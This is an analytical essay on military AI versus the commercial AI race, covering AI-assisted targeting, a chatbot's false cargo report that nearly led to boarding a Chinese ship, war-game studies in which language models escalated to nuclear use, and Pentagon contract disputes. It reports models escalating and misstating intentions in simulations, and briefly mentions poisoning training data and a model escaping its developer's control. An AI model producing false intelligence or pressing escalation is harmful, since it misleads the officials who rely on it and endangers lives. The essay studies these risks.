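Israel has reportedly used two target-generation systems, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a Georgetown University study, classes both as decision-support systems, along with Maven and Ukraine's Delta. Defense One blames the Minab strike on a tendency to find targets faster than they are checked, and says this tendency is even more prominent in the Israeli army.

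The relevant measure of the harm these systems have done in Gaza is the number of people who died because software proposed a target that officers would not otherwise have found. Estimating that number would require the Israeli army's records. The total death toll is a poor measure because Israel would have bombed Gaza without these systems, and its commanders' rules about acceptable civilian deaths may matter more than the software.

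In Ukraine the main question is how far drones can choose their own targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. According to the article, Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, considers the danger to bystanders too high. The article also cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

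These figures are old by the standards of AI, and newer systems may do much better. For now, they suggest that drone makers hold back from full autonomy partly because it doesn't work well enough. This restraint is fragile, because each improvement in accuracy removes some of the reason for it.

### What armies are building

In January 2026 Hegseth promised an "AI-first" American military. Desmarais reports that the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy aims to remove barriers to adopting AI and to invest in projects that keep the United States ahead of its rivals. Under the strategy, Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots through a central website. The 2025 budget law included $145 million for AI that defends against drones, $250 million to expand AI at a Cyber Command centre and $115 million to use AI to speed up nuclear security work.

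The military did not slow its adoption of AI after the Minab strike. On 9 March, nine days later, the deputy defence secretary ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's central AI office by 8 April. Defense One reported that Maven was about to become a "program of record", which would make it easier to fund for many years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military technology, told Desmarais that the armed forces were still in a "trial phase" with AI chatbots, and that testing them in live operations was a terrible practice when lives were at stake.

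China's plans are less visible. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The military wanted decision-support systems for choosing targets, and tools to find American ships and submarines. It also asked for deepfakes, software to recognise people by their walk, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Many projects were small and due within three to six months, which suggests they were quick experiments. Probasco and colleagues write that China's military values decision-support systems partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. Officers in an army that buys software for this reason may be less likely to overrule it.

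The figure of 9,000 includes requests for virtual-reality equipment, data management and factory robots, but none for a major weapons system. A request also isn't evidence that anyone delivered a working product. The study leaves out classified documents, and it doesn't cite individual requests, which are no longer online, so readers can't easily check its examples.

Still, the thousands of requests in the study show that China's military is trying to adopt AI. They cast doubt on a claim by Khlaaf and Giorgos Verdi, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who told Desmarais that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military at all. The claim may be true of systems in service.

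### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters of military AI make the serious counterargument that software could catch mistakes tired people make, such as overlooking notes or trusting old maps. Before a strike, it could compare each target with recent satellite images and public maps and send anything odd to a human. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for this kind of check. It might have saved the children in Minab. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though individual crashes get enormous attention.

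Armies also have selfish reasons to want accuracy. A missile that hits a school instead of the enemy is wasted, and the outrage can reduce support for the government at home and abroad.

But this gives an army a reason to buy weapons that hit what it aims at, and the weapons used in Minab did. The UN mission found that the United States had directed the strikes at the school building itself. The fault was in the choice of target, and armies have less incentive to prevent that kind of mistake because civilians suffer most of the harm. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

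There is little evidence that AI has improved targeting. Palantir's new features reportedly caught anomalies, which is encouraging, but the source is anonymous and no count has been published. In the 2024 accuracy data, human analysts did better than AI, at least at recognising objects. The comparison with cars depends on a public record of how often machines and humans each make mistakes, which armies don't provide. Lewis argues that without assessing the effects of operations that use AI, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

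AI could make strikes more accurate and still leave more civilians dead if an army also strikes more targets. As an invented example, suppose an army without AI strikes 250 targets and 2% of them are mistakes, which makes five. With AI, it halves its error rate to 1% but strikes 1,000 targets, and makes ten mistakes. Albergotti raises the same worry, that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

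The war on Iran so far doesn't support the argument that more strikes end a war sooner. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. One war can't settle the question, but this is the largest test yet of AI-assisted targeting.

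### Identifiable deaths and diffuse harms

The people killed in Minab have been identified, and investigators can give the minute and place of the attack. Commercial products mostly cause harm that is spread over many people, as when a chatbot reinforces users' delusions or a company keeps millions of private conversations. It is often impossible to say which of these people would have been fine otherwise. This harm is easy to undercount, so the military's record may look worse by comparison than it is.

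Military AI also differs from commercial AI in intent, because armies use it to kill people on purpose. The documented toll of AI mistakes in the war on Iran is one school, and a neglected database contributed to that mistake. Including intended deaths would add those at some share of 13,000 targets. Whether they belong in the comparison depends on whether the war was justified and how many of the strikes would have happened without AI.

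The victims can be named, but that hasn't made it easier to hold anyone responsible. Lawsuits over chatbots have pushed companies to make their chatbots safer, but nine months after the strike on Minab, the families had no published American account of why their children died.

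## Could military AI start or widen a war by mistake?

Military AI could start or widen a war by mistake, although it is not known to have done so. The closest known incident was in the spring of 2026, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a chatbot's help. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely such an error is to lead to war, but a war between nuclear powers could kill far more people than the targeting errors in Iran did.

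Military AI could start or widen a war by mistake in three main ways. Leaders may trust false information from an AI system. AI may speed up a crisis until leaders have to decide before anyone can check the facts. Or automated forces on two sides may react to each other faster than humans can step in. These dangers can combine, since a false warning is much more dangerous when leaders have only five minutes to check it.

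### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported an incident from the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account, the analyst entered information about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

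The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. This step may have mattered as much as the original error. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Readers might doubt an answer in a chat window, but in an official format it looks like any other piece of intelligence.

Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to a passage reprinted by the technology site Slashdot in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and another source, said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake about the cargo. The military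 then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

All four sources are anonymous. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It is also not public why officials took a second look, so it is unclear whether a rule required it, meaning the military's checks worked, though very late, or whether the military was lucky that someone happened to be suspicious.

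The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The military does not appear to have since explained what happened or whether it has changed its rules.

Similar errors could arise in many other offices. The Pentagon's AI strategy aims to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which cites CNN. Several officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government.

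### Would a boarding have led to war?

One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". For a war to start, someone would probably still have had to die during the boarding, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to fail to stop the fighting from spreading.

American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993 without using AI. It wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff that lasted weeks, an agreed inspection in a Saudi port found no such ingredients. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

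The *Yinhe* incident shows that a false report about a Chinese ship need not lead to war, and that people can produce one without AI. But the situation in 2026 was more dangerous, because the United States was already at war with Iran and an armed boarding gives people more chances to panic than an agreed inspection does. A clash could have drawn China into the war even if neither Washington nor Beijing had wanted that.

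China's public reaction was restrained, though restraint was easier because the boarding never happened. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. Shen wants China and the United States to agree on ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and he thinks they can do so without sharing military models or sensitive data.

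### Less time to check

AI can shorten the time it takes to analyse intelligence. Commanders could use the time saved to check the results, but an army that fears a faster enemy will be tempted to act sooner instead. American officials already argue that the country must not fall behind in AI, in case it one day has to fight an adversary that can stay ahead of it.

Checking alarms matters so much because surprise attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a surprise attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days.

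A second system of the same quality helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. Both will then give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and when both raise an alarm, it is real about 91% of the time.

But suppose both systems use the same AI model to interpret their data, and this model causes half of each system's false alarms. It then sets off both alarms falsely on one day in 2,000, so a double alarm is real only about 2% of the time. Officers who didn't know about the shared model would treat the second alarm as strong confirmation of the first, although it adds almost none. And a leader who has to decide before the second system reports has only the first alarm, which has a 1% chance of being right.

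### Automated forces that react to each other

If forces respond automatically, one side's mistake becomes a real event, and the other side's software responds to it. Suppose two navies keep armed drones in the same strait, and each navy's software responds to any hostile move with one that is 20% stronger. The tenth response would be about six times as strong as the original move. If each response were 20% weaker instead, the tenth would be about a tenth as strong as the original move, and the incident would fade.

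Human officers can also escalate in this way, but they may take hours or days over each reply, which gives their governments time to talk. Software could exchange ten replies in minutes. Each navy could test its own software thoroughly and still not know how it would behave against the other's, which is secret.

Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general writing for the Arms Control Association, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that groups of advanced AI models may behave in ways nobody programmed or expected, and that small errors could spread from one system to the next. He also says there is no evidence that any military has put truly self-learning AI into service. There is less real-world evidence for AI systems escalating against each other than for the other two dangers. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, whereas the Chinese ship is a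 real case of leaders trusting false information.

### War games with language models

Researchers use war games to study crises that are too rare to observe. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries loosely based on real ones. In each game, the same model played all eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. Some games began in peace, and others began just after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not tell them they were in a simulation.

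All five models in the study escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The results are now mostly of historical interest because the newest models tested date from 2023, but other researchers have reused the study's design.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used the game to test whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They chose Mistral 7B, a small model, partly because it had little safety training and so would be hard to restrain. They scored each action from −2 for peaceful moves, such as disarmament, to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed either the wording of the instructions or the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, and ran ten games with each version, all starting in peace.

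| What the researchers changed | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.37 | |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Told the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Halved the temperature | 3.96 | 38% |
| Cut the temperature almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

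Without any changes, the countries took roughly six nuclear actions across the ten games, but they took none when instructed to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security.

The results show that, at least with one small model, users can reduce escalation a lot by adding an instruction, which costs nothing. But the experiment did not measure whether the countries still achieved their other goals. A model that always recommends calm would be a bad adviser during a real attack. Even with the most effective instruction, the average escalation score had risen to 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 without it.

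In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

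At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of games, at least one model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

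A model's move led to all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose all-out war once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. One of those two moves was already a large nuclear campaign, which GPT-5.2 had described as "strictly limited to military targets".

Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. This supports the worry about rushed decisions. However, Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of storylines, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

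### What can a simulated leader tell us?

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions and the scenarios are deliberately artificial. The 95% figure should not be read as a forecast, because the games had winners and losers and some of the instructions encouraged aggression. One scenario told a leader that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited those words as a reason to press its advantage.

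Payne also had no human players to compare the models with. Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. But even experts know that nobody will die in a game. Fear of nuclear war influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a simulation can't reproduce that fear in people or in software.

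A real commander would probably use a language model as an adviser and could reject its advice, which makes the games seem less relevant. Rivera and colleagues reply that people who face more information than they can handle may come to follow such advice with very little thought. The game results would then matter more, because the human would add little caution.

The finding that carries over best from these experiments is that the models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions and circumstances. An army might test a model in slow-moving scenarios, find it restrained and buy it, but the test would be poor evidence of what the model would advise an hour before a deadline.

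The war games also test a different failure from the one that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship. In that case, the chatbot got a fact wrong, and people decided how to respond. As far as anyone has reported, it did not recommend an attack, so telling it to consider de-escalation would probably not have helped.

### AI and nuclear command

Even if a human always decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, AI can influence what that human believes. The decision comes at the end of a long process in which many people and systems monitor threats, plan responses and pass on information. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many other military systems that are not officially part of this network also feed information into it.

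In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But he thought it almost certain that AI would enter the systems around them.

Suppose a satellite photographs missile launchers leaving a base in a rival country, and image-recognition software identifies them. A language model summarises the finding and some intercepted messages, but wrongly describes an exercise as preparation for war. An analyst copies the summary into an assessment, which a general uses to brief the president. The president decides how to respond, but two AI systems have shaped the briefing, possibly without the president or the general knowing.

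Some nuclear plans make such an error especially dangerous. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a country fires its missiles before the enemy's missiles land, so its leaders may have only minutes to decide. Shanahan warns that people tend to trust machines too much, particularly under stress and time pressure. An enemy could also exploit this, for example by faking a video of a political leader.

AI could make war more likely even when it makes no mistakes. Submarines help prevent nuclear war because they are hard to find, so a country that has them can retaliate even after a surprise attack. If one country's AI could track a rival's submarines, the rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Even a false belief that its submarines could be tracked might create that pressure. Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military has already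 asked companies for tools to find American submarines.

AI could also make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning, helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements and making weapons safer to store. Shanahan does not want to stop armies from adopting AI, but he thinks the danger of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweighs these benefits.

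One of his recommendations was that the United States require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. About half a year later, officials did not learn that AI had helped produce the report about the Chinese ship until they examined it just before the operation. A label on the first page might have prompted them to examine it much sooner.

### Pledges, checks and cautious commanders

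In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, but it is valuable because it rejects one of the most frightening uses of AI, a machine that can launch missiles by itself. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

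These pledges cover the last step in the process. The error about the ship entered near the beginning, and humans made every decision after it. Governments have been less willing to make broader pledges. Shanahan points out that an American-led declaration on military AI originally called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" would have covered intelligence reports, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

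Armies also have layers of checks, and one of them stopped the operation against the Chinese ship. It is hard to know how reassuring this is. Staff may catch hundreds of similar errors much earlier, which would make the case the public heard about a rare exception. Or most errors may go unnoticed because they concern less dramatic things than nuclear components. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told *Global Times* that analysts should keep comparing several sources, as they long have. This works well unless the same AI model has influenced all of the sources.

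Commanders often have good reasons to be cautious. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

Petrov could doubt the warning because something about it looked odd. AI may remove such clues by producing a false report that is detailed, plausible and correctly formatted. But officers who have heard about the Chinese ship may become more suspicious of AI, which would make the next error easier to catch.

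No country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers since 1945. This may show that leaders are very careful with these weapons. Payne suggests it may also reflect luck, since eighty years is a short record and contains only crises that ended without nuclear war.

### A small chance of a very large harm

The danger of accidental war is the best argument against the claim that the commercial race is the greater risk. The argument holds even if military AI is unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose AI contributes to five serious false reports a year about a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose also that one in ten of these reports leads to an armed confrontation, one in ten of those confrontations kills someone, and one in 50 of the deadly confrontations leads to a major war. Each false report then has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a major war, but over twenty years the total chance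 is about 2%, and such a war could kill tens of millions of people.

These figures are invented, and a tenfold change in any of them changes the result about tenfold. But they show why a series of harmless near misses is weak evidence of safety. At this rate, there would be about ten armed confrontations in twenty years, and the most likely outcome would still be no war. The number of false reports could also rise as more staff use AI, even if each tool becomes more accurate.

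A nuclear war started by mistake could do most of its damage within hours, before anyone could learn from the mistake. By contrast, when chatbots harmed vulnerable users, lawsuits followed and later models behaved better.

Critics of the commercial race can argue that a frontier model's escape from its developer's control might also be unlikely, sudden and catastrophic, so the possibility of accidental war does not prove that military AI is the greater danger. But it undermines the claim that military AI is less dangerous because it is narrower or because armies control it better. An AI system with narrow abilities and no control of weapons could still help start a war by making a mistake about a ship's cargo.

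## Can the commercial race and the military one be separated?

In the United States, the commercial race and state-directed military AI overlap too much to weigh as unconnected dangers. The armed forces now use models that companies built while competing for ordinary customers. But a company and an army have different reasons for taking risks with the same model, and they answer to different people when it does harm.

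People who think the comparison makes no sense can cite Google's Gemini. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* article from August 2026 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a Pentagon official who said the military had recently begun using a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That leaves the military little time to run its own tests. Khlaaf had already warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies seemed to allow, and that the Pentagon had just halved its main office for testing new systems. If a company cuts its testing short to beat a rival, the military may be using the undertested model within a week.

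Military AI depends more on the companies than the companies depend on military customers. The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million per company. A year earlier, Whittaker had put the cost of training a single model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies would probably be racing even if no army bought anything from them, but the military would have much less capable AI without the companies.

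### What the contracts show

Documents that The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the Pentagon share data with each other. The provision makes the companies advisers as well as software suppliers, though it would be a stretch to conclude that the Pentagon receives people's chatbot conversations this way.

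Under the contracts, the companies advise on the dangers of their own products, including through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" in which they predict what could go wrong with coming models. The Pentagon reasons that frontier developers know best what they are about to build, which is surely true. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the arrangement is also a conflict of interest, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. A company that wants to sell its next model to the Pentagon has an obvious reason to describe that model's risks as manageable.

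The most disputed contract document concerns refusals. Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, and the public version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the Pentagon's draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final text. OpenAI's contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out everything below it.

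The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to. The request wasn't unreasonable in itself, because a bomb-disposal unit can't use a model that refuses to discuss explosives. But outsiders can't see which refusals the military wanted removed, or whether anything replaced them.

Toh and Mullins point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the Pentagon mostly rents its AI, which limits how well it can oversee the models and the data behind them. For example, taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the American military and its allies.

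### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both phrases from a later court opinion.

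In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to LexBlog, the Pentagon wanted no restrictions on its use of AI beyond those in the law. Officials told the *New York Times* that Anthropic had started with 25 pages of restrictions, but after months of negotiation sought to restrict only the two uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. He argued that Raytheon, which makes missiles, doesn't tell the military whom it may fire them at. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day OpenAI signed a contract that extended its services to classified networks.

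Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label typically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). He formalized the decision on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By then the war with Iran had begun, and Claude was still running inside Maven.

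The ban also reached other companies. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" instead. A Pentagon official said the change was only temporary.

On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she struck down measures including an order for federal agencies to cut ties with the company and a ban on contractors doing even unrelated business with it.

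On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a risk, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. An army has a real problem if its software might refuse an order during an operation.

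Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. They called the security reasons a pretext, partly because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but the court does not appear to have decided.

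The military has largely replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In late October, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the military had found an adequate replacement.

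### Did competition weaken the limits?

A supplier's limits are only as strong as its customer's need for it. Suppose the Pentagon values unrestricted use of the best model at 100 and use within the supplier's limits at 70. If no other company has a usable model, the choice is between 70 and nothing, and the Pentagon accepts the limits. If a rival offers a slightly worse model, worth 90, without limits, the Pentagon switches. The best supplier could then insist only on limits that cost the Pentagon less than 10. (These numbers are invented.)

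The dispute followed this pattern fairly closely. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute. In the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, he said that when "one partner" didn't want to work on the Pentagon's terms, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers".

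Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon appeared to be using its negotiations with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic. She cited press reports that xAI had agreed by 23 February, three days before Anthropic's refusal, to supply classified systems, and that officials hoped the later deals would make Anthropic give way. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks, including Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

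Google withdrew from the US military's Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over the contract, so the protest did not limit what the military could do.

A government finds it harder to drop a supplier that has no close rival. The US government could do without Claude for writing reports, but it would not give up Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced Mythos about two months after the dispute, and a former official recalled that "panic set in" because the Pentagon had just barred itself from using it. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the military's networks, went on using Mythos despite the ban, on what officials called an experimental basis. Anthropic kept a customer, but the case doesn't show that it kept its limits, because it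 isn't public whether its two prohibitions apply to the agency's work.

OpenAI's contract complicates the argument that competition removed the limits. OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic as the supplier, says its contract prohibits the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. After criticism, it amended the contract within days to bar the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The earlier text had mentioned only "private information", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On paper, the contract now has a fairly detailed limit on one of the two uses.

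The Intercept interprets OpenAI's deal as still allowing anything the government considers legal. If that is right, Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the law allowed the use, whereas OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's account of what the law already forbids. That difference matters most for autonomous weapons because, as Warren notes, no American law prohibits them. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that policy is easier to change than a law would be.

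Anthropic faced pressure from the state as well as from competition. If rival suppliers had been enough, the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, which Judge Lin's ruling leaves it free to do. Hegseth instead threatened the company's business with other contractors, which no ordinary customer could have done. Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to reject a supplier's limits, while the use of state power meant that a supplier asking for limits also risked losing other customers.

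Some people who worry about military AI don't want companies to set these limits. Khlaaf called it a "worrying development" that companies can decide questions in war that are ultimately the state's responsibility. The appeals court started from the opposite position but reached a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. A supplier's prohibition would be a poor substitute for a law, but it has some value while the law has gaps.

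### How commercial data reaches governments

Governments get personal data from companies mainly by demanding it, as the police did to obtain a Nebraska mother's Facebook messages from Meta, or by buying it. A demand normally concerns particular people and gives the company a chance to object, while a purchase can cover everyone in a dataset without those people ever finding out.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that US government authorities may lawfully buy commercially available information from data brokers. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Toh and Mullins report that Maven holds data from brokers, the open web and military sensors.

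Each record may reveal little on its own. Suppose a broker sells the movements of a million phones in one city, without their owners' names. Three hundred of the phones are in the same apartment building most nights, and only one of those is at a certain school on weekdays. The school's website lists its teachers, and property records show that one of them owns a flat in the building. The buyer now has her name and can see from the same data which clinic, mosque or political meeting she visits.

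An analyst could always have done this for one person. Suppose, using invented times, that a profile takes an analyst two hours and software ten seconds. In a year, 100 analysts working 2,000 hours each could produce 100,000 profiles. The software could produce as many in less than twelve days on one machine. Simple programs could do the matching in this example, but language models can also read court records, social media posts and other unstructured text, and identify which of them concern the same person.

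Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for refusing. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI can "assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". According to the same article, Anthropic has reportedly claimed that the government wanted to use AI for bulk analysis of intelligence data on people, including Americans.

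OpenAI's amendment explicitly covers purchased data but prohibits only deliberate surveillance. Warren asked whether the Pentagon's contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which analysts looking for one person also collect data on others. A technical safeguard inside the model probably couldn't fill this gap. Amodei called such safeguards "safety theatre" because a model can't distinguish a customer's own records from a broker's, or an American's from a foreigner's. The limit therefore depends mostly on whether the Pentagon follows it.

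Even a perfect ban on domestic surveillance would not protect most of the companies' users, who live outside the United States. Irion argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that such limits make everyone else a legitimate target for mass surveillance. Privacy International adds that no consumer company would dare publish a privacy policy that protected only Americans, yet the companies accept such a distinction in their military contracts.

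This trade in personal data grew out of advertising, not the commercial AI race. But the race makes the models that can analyze the data improve faster, and companies offer those models to the same government that buys the data.

### Personal data inside the models

In the 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker argue that personal data in commercial models is also a military risk. Because nobody can reliably remove personal information from a trained model, armies can use these models to identify, track and target people. Their enemies can do the same, because anyone can buy the models or download them for free. A country's companies could therefore help a foreign army find that country's soldiers and officials.

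*Mind the Gap* also argues that a shared model gives an enemy new ways to attack. If an army's system is based on a public model, the enemy can study the public version for weaknesses. It can also plant misleading text on websites in the hope that companies will include it in their training data. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep both military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

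The point about shared weaknesses is more convincing than the point about memorised facts. A model's memory of any particular person is unreliable and soon out of date, so an army that wanted to find someone would do better with fresh location data from a broker. But a weakness in a shared model affects every system built on it. The military can reduce this danger by adapting its own version and testing it privately, but that takes time, and commercial models are attractive because they are ready within days.

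The military would also lose some capability if the two races were separated. An official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription, because the official's government chatbot couldn't build agents or read email. If the approved systems are that much slower, some staff may be tempted to take official work home.

### "What about China?"

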